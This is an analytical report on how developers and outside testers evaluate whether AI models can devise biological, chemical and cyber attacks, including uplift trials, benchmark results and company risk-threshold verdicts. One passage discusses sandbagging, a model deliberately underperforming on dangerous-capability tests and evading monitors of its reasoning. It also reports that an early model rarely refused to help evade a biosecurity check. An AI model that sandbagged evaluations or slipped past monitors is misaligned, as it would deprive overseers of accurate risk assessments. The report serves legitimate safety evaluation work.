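One reservation is that one model saved time and money by using progress a different model had already made on the same target. Another is that nobody was defending the practice systems, so the agents did not have to avoid detection. Neither changes the main point that a person no longer needs to understand an AI system's advice to benefit from it. A trial that gives people a chatbot and measures how well they hack would now miss most of what AI can add. Laboratory trials will stay useful for longer, because somebody still has to do the physical work.

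### What the trials show about devising plans

Trials with people show very little directly about whether AI systems can devise dangerous plans. In every trial the researchers supplied the goal, and often much of the method. One of Zhang and colleagues' tasks came with the scientific paper that described the method. Nobody told Active Site's participants how to reach the result, but they were looking for procedures that biologists already use. The people and agents who attempted RAND's challenges also had to find their own way through a system, although the designers knew that a way existed. These tasks belong in the middle rows of the cook's table, where the cook fills in missing steps or picks a known recipe.

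The researchers had good reasons to test people on known procedures. A known procedure has a right answer, so they can tell whether a participant has succeeded. Such tasks also suit the lower thresholds, which concern known weapons. But a person can do well at them by finding a good source, with or without a model's help, without inventing anything.

The failures are somewhat more informative. Choosing a workable combination of materials is a small piece of planning, and the models of mid-2025 often got it wrong, even though anyone who examined the data closely could have found the correct answer. Novices often did not notice the mistakes. Someone who asked an AI system for an entirely new plan would find its mistakes just as hard to spot, and would have no published method to compare it with. Newer models have corrected several of these errors, so the failures are weaker evidence of what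 AI can plan today than of how much a novice depends on the plan being right.

Anthropic's second trial with Mythos Preview came closer to testing whether the model could devise a plan itself. Ten PhD-level biologists had up to 16 hours to construct a detailed plan for a biological catastrophe with the model's help. The graders found no plan that was both much improved by that help and likely to succeed. They also noticed that the model sometimes developed a participant's unworkable idea at length without questioning it. The trial could not measure uplift because all ten participants had the model. It also could not isolate what the model would have devised, because the participants contributed their own ideas.

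Righetti expects trials of expert teams working on novel designs to be much harder to run than Active Site's. Expert teams are harder to recruit than novices, success is harder to define when nobody has done the work before, and the research needs closer oversight. He wants researchers to begin piloting such trials now, because the first trial designs will probably need several revisions.

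## How can testers tell an invented plan from a recalled one?

A test of whether a model can devise plans can mislead in two ways. A plan that looks original may be one that somebody else devised and the model recalled from its training data, the huge collection of text it learned from. And a model that produces nothing new may be capable of more than its testers drew out.

Remembered answers can inflate scores. Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) mention in *Cybench* an earlier experiment with tasks from a hacking competition. Claude 3 beat the median human score on the tasks from the 2022 finals but scored zero on those from 2023, which appeared after its training data ended. Harder tasks would have lowered the human scores too, so the model had probably learned from the 2022 tasks or their published solutions.

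A remembered idea is harder to detect than a remembered answer because the model can put it in different words. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to assume that 50 AI-written research documents were copied and to look for the sources. The experts traced 12 of the documents (24%) to earlier work whose authors confirmed the overlap. Seven of the 12 matched an existing method point by point, and all seven had passed an automatic check for copied ideas. The experts saw only AI-written documents, so the result does not show that AI copies more than people do. Experts given the same instructions would presumably find some copying in human proposals too.

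Knowing whether a model invented a dangerous plan or recalled it helps predict what the model could do next, though it makes no difference to someone who receives the plan. A model that only recalls plans is limited to what people have written down, and defenders can read the same literature. Testers have four main ways to tell invented plans from recalled ones.

| Remedy | What a success shows | What it leaves open |
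|---|---|---|
| Withhold information step by step | The model can supply what the testers left out | Whether it worked this out or remembered it |
| Use problems that arose after training | The model did not remember the answer | Whether a familiar method was enough |
| Use unpublished results | The model neither remembered the answer nor looked it up | Whether a small set of results is typical |
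| Grade novelty and performance separately | The idea works and seems new | Whether the graders missed an earlier source |

### Withholding information

Testers can give a model the same task with more or less information and compare the scores. Computer security suits this method because a program can check whether an attack on a practice system worked.

Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, tested GPT-4 on 15 publicly disclosed software flaws. Given the public description of each flaw, it exploited 13 (87%) in at least one of five attempts. Without the descriptions, it identified the right flaw in five cases but exploited only one of them (7% of the 15), so the descriptions evidently helped it exploit flaws as well as find them. Memory probably doesn't explain the high score, because 11 of the flaws became public after GPT-4's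 training data ended, and it exploited nine of those.

Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from hacking competitions, includes a similar comparison. In one mode the model gets only the goal, and in the other a series of questions leads it through the intermediate steps. This guidance made little difference. Of eight models, four scored higher with it, three lower and one the same. GPT-4o solved two more tasks with guidance, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved one fewer. Comparisons of this kind are informative only if the model does well with full information. A model that fails even when given most of the plan lacks the skill to carry it out, so its failure without guidance doesn't show whether it can devise one.

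Models now often solve test tasks without guidance. *BountyBench* (2025), a test based on flaws for which companies had paid rewards, predicted that test conditions giving models little information would become more useful as models improved. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that by June 2026 Claude Mythos Preview had nearly reached the highest possible score on Cybench without guidance. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning from Stanford's AI Index that tests "intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months."

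Newer tests give the AI less information. When *CVE-Bench* (2025) came out, agents exploited up to 13% of its web application flaws without descriptions of them and 25% with descriptions. OpenAI now runs that test without descriptions or source code. In *AgentCyberRange*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) built practice networks with three levels of hints. GPT-5.5 did best of the six systems they tried.

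| Test | Model | Less information | More information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues, disclosed flaws | GPT-4 | 7% | 87% |
| Cybench, competition tasks | GPT-4o | 12.5% | 17.5% |
| Cybench, competition tasks | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 15.0% |
| *CVE-Bench*, web applications | Best result in each condition | 13% | 25% |
| Liu and colleagues, web applications | GPT-5.5 | 16.1% | 33.0% |
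| Liu and colleagues, internal networks | GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 46.3% |

GPT-5.5 kept between half and two thirds of its score without the extra hints, while GPT-4 kept less than a tenth. This suggests that models have become less dependent on instructions, but the tasks and hints differ too much to measure the change. Extra information can also constrain an agent. One agent in *CVE-Bench* did better without descriptions of the flaws, because it was free to look for easier flaws.

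AI systems have improved most at finding flaws. *Antiproof* (2026) describes an AI system that received only the software projects behind BountyBench and found 44 of 46 known flaws. The best previously reported rate was 20%. But those flaws had been public for at least a year, so the training data of some of the underlying models may have included descriptions of them. *Antiproof* therefore adds a second set of flaws that became public in 2025 and 2026, after the training data of some of its models ended.

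### Problems the model cannot have seen

Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, went further and chose 21 Windows flaws from after the training cutoff of every model they tested. Mythos Preview triggered 18 and built complete attacks from eight. Opus 4.8 triggered 15 and built no complete attacks. The models cannot have remembered these flaws, but they started with more than a goal. Xiao and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, gave them Microsoft's fixes and public advisories, because they wanted to know how quickly an attacker could exploit a flaw after its repair. The test is good evidence that a model can fill in a missing method, which belongs in the middle of the cook's table.

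Testers also have to keep collecting new flaws, because the next model's training data may include the current ones and people's analyses of them. They have to stop the model from looking up the answer, too. Xiao and colleagues cut off network access, a precaution that seems even more important since the Hugging Face break-in.

Unpublished results are even safer. OpenAI's Bio-Probe tests whether a model can predict the outcomes of biology experiments, using 21 results that seven academics had not yet shared publicly, as Turner (2026) reports in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*. But finding enough researchers who will share results before publication is difficult.

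Sometimes a model finds an answer that the testers didn't have. In Liu and colleagues' tests, AI systems discovered flaws outside the benchmark, including previously unknown ones in popular software. No answer key contained these flaws, so the systems probably didn't recall them. But testers can't plan for such discoveries, and a model that makes none may have had nothing to find.

### Judging novelty and results separately

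OpenAI's EUREKA-Bench, which asks models for new methods in computational biology, scores novelty and accuracy separately because an idea can be new without being useful, and vice versa. A computer can measure accuracy, but novelty is harder to establish. A grader can prove that an idea is old by finding its source, but can't rule out a source that the search missed.

AI graders are not yet a good substitute for human experts. Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, reconstructed the research questions behind 746 computer science papers and had models write alternatives from the same background literature. AI judges rated the models' questions as highly novel, and preferred them even more strongly when they saw them side by side with the papers' own questions. Experts preferred the papers' questions, and found many of the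 models' questions narrow or tied to a single source. The scoring compared the best of a model's five questions with one human question, which may explain some of the AI judges' preference but hardly explains why the experts disagreed with them.

Experts have trouble judging novelty too. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, compared 49 ideas from language technology researchers with 49 from an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They put all the ideas into the same style so reviewers could not recognize the AI's writing. On a ten-point scale, reviewers gave the AI ideas an average of 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84, a statistically significant difference. The AI ideas scored slightly lower for feasibility, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

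The human researchers did not submit their best ideas. Most thought of theirs on the spot, and on average they ranked them at about the top 43% of their past ideas. The reviewers also often disagreed. Si and colleagues split them into two groups and compared which ideas each group ranked near the top or bottom. The groups agreed only 56% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The best AI judge scored 53%.

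*The Ideation–Execution Gap* shows how much the reviewers had overrated the AI ideas. In this follow-up, 43 researchers carried out ideas from the first study, spending an average of 103 hours on each. They could adjust the details of the experiments but not the central method.

| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
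| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The study is good evidence that reviewers overrated the AI ideas on paper. The clearest sign is that the ideas' effectiveness scores fell once they were carried out. Their novelty scores also fell, but carrying out an idea does not change how novel it is. The second group of reviewers may have judged novelty differently because they had a full paper with results. The human ideas scored higher in the end, but this is weak evidence that they were better, because none of the final differences was statistically significant when each idea was counted once.

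Studies of newer models disagree about how well AI systems come up with ideas. *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) compared economics papers by AI systems and people, and found that the AI papers trailed by more in the quality of their ideas (2.23 standard deviations) than in execution (0.90). But in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI systems proposed training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior in models, such as deception, and their best methods worked better than those of 28 experienced researchers. Giving the AI systems human ideas to start from did not improve their results. The comparison favored the AI systems somewhat, since the researchers had at most eight hours and could not refine their methods over repeated attempts.

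The type of feedback may explain the difference. A benchmark shows within hours or days whether a training method reduces deception, while people have to judge whether an economic question is worth asking. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a review of AI systems for research, calls an idea's value "only weakly observable" when someone proposes it, because it depends on experiments that nobody has run.

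If a test runs the plan and scores only the final result, a good plan can fail because it was carried out badly. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), AI models turned research ideas into code. On one task, 84% of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's ideas ran successfully when the same model implemented them, but only 42% did when GPT-5 implemented them.

### Evidence from mathematics

The strongest evidence that AI can devise something new comes from mathematics. In 2026, AI systems proved several major theorems that had been open for decades. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes the announcement of a proof, made with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Testers can largely rule out recall by using famous open problems, because training data cannot contain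 a proof that nobody has found. Such proofs may use published methods, as human proofs do, but the complete argument is new.

AI's supposed inability to produce new ideas is therefore no longer a reason to think it cannot devise dangerous plans. Anyone who still believes it cannot needs evidence about dangerous plans in particular.

Such evidence may exist, because mathematics has an advantage that most other fields lack. A proof checker gives its verdict at once, so an AI system can produce thousands of bad ideas and keep the one that works. Suppose that one in every 1,000 of a model's ideas is right, and that each attempt is independent. With 3,000 attempts, the chance of at least one right idea is

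1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

and the checker identifies which one it is. If each idea instead needed a month in a laboratory, testing 3,000 of them one after another would take 250 years. The model would be equally inventive in both cases. Plans in the physical world also require materials that may be hard to get, and people who can judge which ideas deserve a test and why an experiment failed.

The goals also differ. Mathematicians had already stated exactly what needed proof and agreed that it was worth proving. Someone looking for a new kind of threat starts with a much vaguer goal and must first decide what to attempt. Experts in Sinhahajari and colleagues' study found that models were weak at a harmless version of that task, choosing a good research question.

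Biology is less like mathematics in this respect than computer security is, but an AI model that could reliably predict the results of experiments would be a rough checker that could rule out most bad ideas before any laboratory work. That makes tests like Bio-Probe relevant to devising plans, even though they don't require the model to devise any.

### Why a negative result may be wrong

Testers can miss much of a model's ability if they do too little to elicit it. When GPT-4 had the descriptions, it exploited 87% of the flaws in at least one of five attempts, but only 40% of its individual attempts succeeded. Its agent software was 91 lines long and had no separate planning component. Fang and colleagues thought such a component might improve the results, so the 7% of flaws that GPT-4 exploited without descriptions is not a good estimate of the most it could do.

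No single setup suits every model. On Cybench with guidance, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 15.0% to 27.5% when it had three attempts and a more flexible way of using the computer. Without guidance, the same change in tools cut GPT-4o's score from 17.5% to 10.0%.

Repeated attempts also help less when a model has to come up with ideas. Si and colleagues had their AI system generate 4,000 ideas on each topic, and only about 200 were distinct. To get more distinct ideas, testers may need to vary the instructions or give the model different material to work from.

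Testers need to put in more or less effort depending on which attacker the test is meant to represent. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI asked two leading experts in pandemic science to try to draw out ideas for biological threats with minimal, open-ended prompts. The experts were imitating an attacker who has no specialist knowledge and is still looking for an idea. If the model does poorly in such a test, that is some reassurance about that attacker, but much less about a team of specialists who would work with the model for months.

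More effort may not help if the model recognizes a test of dangerous abilities, because it could deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests than GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz notes that scores on the tests for OpenAI's High level in biology fell slightly, and worries that sandbagging may have played a part. He has no direct evidence, and small drops between versions can have ordinary causes. Testers cannot count on reading the model's reasoning to detect sandbagging, because OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors of that reasoning in some tests.

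Sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, can explain a model's failure but not its success. A model that succeeds may have remembered the solution or cheated, but testers can investigate both possibilities by checking dates, sources and records of what the model did. It is much harder to find out whether a model that failed could have succeeded.

### Findings that outsiders cannot check

OpenAI kept the details of the experts' exercise secret and published a short overall verdict. The experts worked in a secure environment and shared details only within the testing group. OpenAI explained that specific findings could be dangerous because they might draw attention to harmful ideas. This is a good reason for secrecy, even about ideas the experts considered unworkable, since another reader might see how to fix them.

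Because the list of threats is secret, outsiders cannot correct the experts if they mistake an old idea for a new one or dismiss an idea that would have worked. By contrast, Si and colleagues published four of their AI system's research proposals, and Gupta and Pruthi later traced two of them to earlier papers. Two experts are also very few, given how often Si and colleagues' reviewers disagreed about harmless ideas.

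A company could let specialists with security clearances repeat the exercise independently and report whether they reached the same conclusion. It could also publish how many hours the experts spent, how many prompts they tried and how they graded the answers, without revealing any of the ideas.

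## Can AI devise new biological or chemical threats?

By the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both tested whether their strongest models could help create biological or chemical weapons that nobody has made before. Anthropic concluded in September that Claude Mythos 5.1 fell short of its CB-2 threshold, and OpenAI concluded in November that GPT-6.2 fell short of its Critical threshold. The models answer difficult biology questions far better than most specialists. But experts who asked them for new threats, or for help planning one, mostly found their ideas weak or their judgement poor. Very few experts have tried this. Anthropic is also less sure of its conclusion than it was at the start of the year.

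### OpenAI's harmless stand-ins

OpenAI ran biology tests on GPT-6.2 for the High and Critical levels, plus additional ones for information only. Mowshowitz sees a little progress on the Critical tests. He doubts that the models deserve a Critical rating, but he isn't confident about that. OpenAI gives biology and chemistry a single rating, although its headings for the High and Critical tests mention only biological capabilities, so the rating is probably based on less evidence for chemistry.

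Testing directly for a Critical ability would mean creating the danger, so OpenAI has begun trying harmless tasks that require some of the same abilities. Turner describes three of these tasks.

| Exploratory test | The model's task | Related ability |
|---|---|---|
| EUREKA-Bench | Develop a new computational method for predicting biological results | Inventing something that works |
| Bio-Probe | Estimate how likely an experiment is to support a hypothesis | Telling good ideas from bad ones |
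| Simulated laboratory run | Plan and carry out several weeks of simulated laboratory work | Turning a goal into a result without human help |

EUREKA-Bench includes tasks such as predicting what enzymes do and how stable proteins are. OpenAI argues that open-ended creativity in science could lead to dangerous lines of research that are hard to anticipate, and that creativity on a harmless problem is a useful proxy.

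The test scores novelty and accuracy separately, so it doesn't show how many methods are both. If five of a model's ten methods are novel and the other five are accurate, the model scores 50% on each without having invented anything that works. A model whose methods were often both novel and accurate could devise an approach from a goal, as in the fifth row of the cook's table. But OpenAI supplies a precise goal and a computer can measure success, while someone looking for a new threat has neither advantage.

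In Bio-Probe, the model receives a hypothesis and some background on the experiment, then gives the probability that the results supported the hypothesis. The results are unpublished, which rules out recall, but there are only 21 of them. If a model predicted 15 correctly (a hypothetical figure), the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy would run from about 50% to 86%, so it might be no better than a coin toss. Researchers also tend to test hypotheses they believe in. If 15 of the 21 experiments had supported their hypotheses, a model that always answered "yes" would have done equally well.

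Sequitur Research's simulated laboratory run is closest to the part of the Critical definition about working without human intervention. GPT-6.2 Astra had to modify three harmless organisms and design a two-stage check of its own results. Nobody steered it after the run started, so it had to design the experiment, operate instruments, handle samples, recover from mistakes and interpret the data itself.

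The simulation assumed an advanced, well-resourced facility, which few attackers have. It also probably left out many of the small practical problems that stop real projects. A simulation's designers can't include details that they don't know matter, just as the laser builders whom Collins interviewed couldn't pass such details on. OpenAI has not yet set a score that it would consider concerning.

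### Two experts look for new threats

OpenAI worked with two pandemic experts to directly test threat ideation, the ability to come up with possible threats from open-ended prompts. The experts used a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards and tried to draw out sensitive, non-public information about existing and novel threats. OpenAI reported that the model "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation". It struggled to combine known biological concepts into creative or novel threats.

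This is the most direct public evidence about whether GPT-6.2 can devise a biological threat. The experts knew enough to recognize a good idea, and OpenAI had removed the model's safeguards, so they could not have caused the poor result.

But two people can easily miss an ability that others would find. If 78% of similar experts could have drawn a convincing new threat out of the model, two chosen at random would still both fail about 5% of the time (0.22 × 0.22 ≈ 0.05). By the usual 95% standard, two failures therefore rule out only shares above 78%. A success would have been much more informative, because one convincing new threat would have shown that the ability exists.

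The published verdict also includes no comparison, either with the ideas of untrained attackers or with the performance of GPT-6 Astra. Uplift depends on how much better the model's ideas are than what an attacker would have thought of alone, and an idea that a leading expert calls weak may still be better than anything an untrained attacker would have come up with.

The exercise therefore shows at most that an untrained person who types a few short prompts into this model will probably not get a good idea for a new biological threat. The pilot could be more useful if OpenAI repeats it on later models with the same experts and instructions, because even two people might notice a large improvement.

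### SecureBio's independent tests

SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release and delivered its final report 18 days after first getting access. It found mixed changes from earlier models and no "distinct step change in biological capabilities", according to the summary it published afterwards, *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026).

The model scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, roughly three percentage points more than GPT-6 Astra and almost three times the experts' 21.6%. It scored about the same on a revised version with answers that are harder to guess through shortcuts, which suggests the high score reflects real knowledge. It improved modestly on the human pathogens test but did worse than GPT-6 Astra on molecular biology and on a set of highly specialized questions. It scored far above the typical expert on all these tests. SecureBio excluded questions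 that the model refused to answer, so the scores measure what it knows rather than how much help an ordinary user would get.

These scores show that the model knows a lot of virology, so a lack of facts alone does not explain why it failed to come up with new threats. It may be bad at combining facts in new ways, as the two experts believed, or it may need more than short, open-ended prompts to use what it knows. Repeating the exercise with longer instructions and more background material could help tell these explanations apart, but it would also make the exercise more dangerous to run.

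SecureBio also gave the model published papers about biological AI tools and had it rebuild the tools by itself. Without safeguards, the model scored between 77.9% and 106.6% across the tasks, and some of its versions outperformed the published ones. Rebuilding the tools is a demanding case of carrying out a given plan and filling in what the papers leave out.

EUREKA-Bench requires models to devise a new method in the same broad field. Giving one model both kinds of task, matched for difficulty, would show how much of its ability depends on someone else supplying the idea. Nobody could publish such tasks for threats, but there is no obvious obstacle to doing so for harmless computational biology.

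SecureBio considered a problem with safeguards its most important finding. In one test, an early version of the model, with OpenAI's separate filters switched off, rarely refused to help evade a biosecurity check. OpenAI replaced it with a version that always refused.

### Designing a protein and devising a threat

General-purpose models can already design new biological molecules. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) describes how the models used reasoning and code to design proteins, which researchers usually do with specialized biology models. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed signs of attaching to all five target molecules. *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026), an article from UA.News, reports that about 11% of the designs attached to their targets. Specialized models helped supply the sequences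 and choose the candidates, so the results are not due to GPT-6.2 alone.

A success rate of 11% may sound low, but it is high enough to be useful. If each design has an 11% chance of success, independently of the others, a laboratory that tests 20 of them has a 90% chance of finding at least one that works:

1 − 0.89²⁰ ≈ 90%

The model devised the proteins in the sense that they were new and it was not following a recipe for them. But people had chosen the targets, and a laboratory could measure whether a protein attached to its target, so the task had much the same advantages as proving a known conjecture.

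Devising a new threat is a much larger and vaguer task than designing a binding protein, which has to do one measurable job in a test tube. Someone devising a threat first has to decide what would be harmful, then judge how it would behave in the world and whether anyone could make and use it. A binding test can't measure most of that. The protein result is therefore good evidence that GPT-6.2 can supply a new component when a person knows what to ask for, and it hardly conflicts with the two experts' finding that the model is bad at deciding what to make.

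The gap is probably smaller in chemistry, because a new toxic compound may be a threat in itself. The scientists who used Claude to work on new toxic compounds already had a purpose, so a model's weakness at devising threats would hardly have mattered to them.

### Anthropic's verdicts on CB-2

Anthropic has had to decide several times in 2026 whether a Claude model could help develop novel weapons. It has reached the same answer each time, though its confidence in that answer has changed.

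| Model | Anthropic's judgement |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Cannot yet give well-resourced groups uplift with novel weapons |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Below CB-2 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Below CB-2, but "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" |
| Claude Opus 5 | Below CB-2, with no more chemical or biological risk than Mythos 5 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Below CB-2, with some uncertainty |

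The judgement on Opus 4.6 comes from Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026). Anthropic also judged that the model could not help novices enough for them to develop such weapons. Even so, it rated the risk from novel weapons "low", with "substantial uncertainty", rather than "very low", its rating for the other three categories of catastrophic risk. It called the danger from novel weapons "inherently uncertain", whereas for known weapons there are at least past attempts to learn from.

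A few months later, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". This is a large change from February, but easy to overlook because the formal verdict was again "not CB-2".

Anthropic had also revised CB-2 in May, which changed what the verdict meant. Under the new wording, a model "below CB-2" cannot replace scarce experts, but it may still help with novel weapons. Anthropic's description of Mythos 5 comes close to the "significant help" that the old wording required. The description does not specify how destructive the weapons it could help with are, so it is unclear whether the model would have crossed the old threshold.

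To keep Mythos 5 from attackers, Anthropic relied on more than the verdict and released the model in two forms. Fable 5, for general use, has additional safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and computer security. Mythos 5 does not have those safeguards, and only a small number of trusted partners could use it at first.

The November 2026 models have the same arrangement. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that both names refer to the same underlying model, and that organizations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for Mythos through a recently expanded verification program. This gives the more capable version to trained people with laboratories, who could do the most with it, so safety depends heavily on how well Anthropic checks their intentions.

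### Ideas without judgement

Anthropic's evidence on Mythos Preview comes from one automated evaluation relevant to CB-2 and from people who tried to get dangerous help from the model. These people were expert red teamers and participants in the trials on virology protocols and on planning a biological catastrophe. In the catastrophe trial, the model sometimes failed to question participants' unworkable ideas.

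Red-teamers found similar weaknesses in Mythos 5.1. The model did not show an expert's strategic judgement, such as knowing which approaches to pursue and which to drop. Its ideas were below expert level, and its confidence in its technical guidance was a poor indicator of whether the guidance was right. These weaknesses were the main reason Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed CB-2.

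Poor judgement is costly when each idea takes a long time to test. Suppose a model offers 20 ideas that all sound equally promising, only one of them works, and testing each takes two months. A team that tries them one after another in random order will need 21 months on average to find the one that works. If a specialist can discard 15 of the bad ones by reading them, the average falls to six months. (The figures are invented, and they assume that the specialist never discards the good idea.)

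The example also shows that poor judgement reduces a model's usefulness more for novices than for experts. A novice would not know which ideas to discard and would have to trust the model, while a team with a good specialist can ignore most of the bad advice and keep the occasional useful idea. Poor judgement is therefore strong evidence that a model falls short of CB-2, which requires it to replace such a specialist, but weaker evidence that it falls short of OpenAI's Critical level, which it can reach by enabling an expert.

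The two companies also found different weaknesses. OpenAI's experts imitated someone with no specialist knowledge and found that the model was not creative enough. Anthropic's biologists brought their own knowledge and ideas, and found that the model was not critical enough of those ideas. A model could improve at one without improving at the other. If it learned to reject bad ideas but still had few good ones, it would help experts check their own, whereas a more creative but no more critical model would produce more ideas that someone else had to sort through.

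Bio-Probe could help track the second weakness, because predicting whether an experiment will support a hypothesis is a narrow form of telling workable ideas from unworkable ones. Strategic judgement is harder to test this way because it includes decisions about money, time and people, which usually have no known correct answers.

### An outside review of the Mythos 5.1 decision

Outside reviewers who examined the public evidence agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably does not cross CB-2, but they were much less satisfied with how Anthropic had reached that conclusion.

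Their first objection was that the decision depended too heavily on the opinions of a few people. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part in these evaluations, and only three gave feedback on how much the model could help with chemical weapons and whether the results were feasible. Small groups of experts can disagree widely, as Si and colleagues found with harmless research ideas. The reviewers wanted Anthropic to recruit more experts and also to add new automated tests, since lengthy expert evaluations may become impractical as models improve faster. As far as they knew, Anthropic had introduced no new automated test for CB-2 since May 28, 2026.

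In that most recent test, a model has to analyze biological sequences and design new ones. As in the protein work, the testers set the goal, so the test measures a skill that a specialist on a weapons team might need, not whether the model could think of a threat.

The reviewers suspected that Anthropic had given the model too small a computing budget to do its best. People who took the test could spend two to three hours on it. The model had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor, and one million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A million tokens cost about $50, while researchers with the right skills earn roughly $150 to $250 an hour. The reviewers estimated that the people had two to ten times the model's resources.

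Matching the human budget would make the comparison fairer, but it would still be a low limit for CB-2, which concerns well-resourced teams. With $1 million, such a team could pay for the test's token budget 20,000 times. Extra attempts may bring little improvement, but testing at a single budget can't show whether they do. The reviewers suggested that Anthropic publish how the score changes as the budget grows. If the score levels off early, the low limit did not matter, but if it is still rising at a million tokens, the test underestimated what a well-resourced attacker could get from the model.

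The reviewers objected most strongly to the lack of outside assessment. Before releasing Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave outside testers a nearly final version so they could examine risks such as those from the model acting autonomously. Anthropic reports that METR's findings were consistent with its own. It disclosed no comparable assessment of chemical and biological risks, even though its evidence on those risks was more subjective and its confidence had fallen.

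The reviewers ask that, at minimum, an outside assessor see all the non-public evidence, be able to ask follow-up questions, and publish a conclusion about the risk. The assessor would not have to repeat the experiments or publish the details. SecureBio has already done something similar for one of Anthropic's risk reports.

OpenAI went further with GPT-6.2 Astra by giving SecureBio a version without safeguards and letting it choose its own methods. Its interim findings led OpenAI to change the model's refusals before release. SecureBio's published benchmarks cover knowledge, reproducing known tools, evading a safeguard and the model's refusals, but none measures whether the model can devise a new threat. The only public evidence on that question is still the judgment of the two experts OpenAI invited.

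## Can AI devise its own cyberattacks?

Computer security offers much more public evidence than biology about what AI can devise, because attacks on software can be tested almost immediately. A model can test an attack on a program and try something else a few seconds later, without materials or a laboratory. It can also practice on a private copy of the target without alerting the target's owner. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, expects that AI may have some of its largest and earliest effects in this field, which is entirely digital and has a tight feedback loop between training a model and using it.

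AI may gain this ability without developers aiming for it. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) sees hacking skill as increasingly a by-product of models getting generally better at programming and at working without supervision.

Hacking involves several abilities, though, and quick feedback helps with some more than others. A model may exploit a flaw described to it, find a flaw nobody knows about, or plan a whole operation from only a goal. When a model attacks a single program, it gets immediate feedback on whether the attack worked. But an intruder in a company's network may not know whether anyone has noticed, and a failed attempt can warn the defenders.

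### Known flaws

OpenAI's case for rating GPT-6 Astra Critical in September 2026 began with ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. For each flaw, the model receives the vulnerable software, the fix and a short description of the flaw. It gets full marks if it runs code of its own choice in at least one of five attempts, and partial credit for progress toward that. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort tested.

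OpenAI suspects that memory inflated this score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw described to it, recalled a different published flaw, and succeeded with that one. This was resourceful, but it was more like choosing another known attack than inventing a new one.

OpenAI therefore built an internal successor test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39.0% on it and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 11.5%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*.

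The drop from 100% to 39% is not a good measure of how much memory had helped. Since 39% of 20 flaws is 7.8, the new figure presumably averages repeated attempts, whereas ExploitBench counts the best of five. If every attempt had a 39% chance of success, at least one attempt in five would succeed

1 − 0.61⁵ ≈ 92%

of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because some flaws are harder than others and a model that fails once on a hard one will probably fail again. The comparison between the two models is more reliable, and it shows Astra succeeding more than three times as often as its predecessor on flaws that it could not have remembered.

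The model still had a description of each flaw, so the test measured whether it could work out the missing method. But Astra also found two zero-days during the test and used them in its attacks. Nobody had described these flaws to it, and there was no published solution for it to recall.

### Unknown flaws

Earlier models had also helped find unknown flaws. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers found several, including two in V8, using a version of GPT-5.6 meant for security work. In most such work, a person tells the model where to look, suggests ideas and stops it from following dead ends, so it is hard to tell whether the person or the model devised the attack.

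OpenAI removed that help in its expert-led assessments of Astra. The experts could supervise the model for safety and check its results, but they could not give it knowledge or ideas or steer its research. OpenAI gave Astra a goal, the target's source code and ready-to-run versions of it, standard tools and web access. Astra could divide the work among up to 64 subagents, which are other AI agents working in parallel. If each attempt took a minute (an invented figure), 64 subagents could make about 46,000 attempts in 12 hours.

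Astra produced a working attack on a widely used browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that the browser version it had attacked lacked some of the public release's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. Astra also found several unknown flaws in an operating system hardened with extra protections, and gained full control of the system within 12 hours. OpenAI wrote on September 1 that the final attack combined several of these flaws, but its system card says the attack needed only one.

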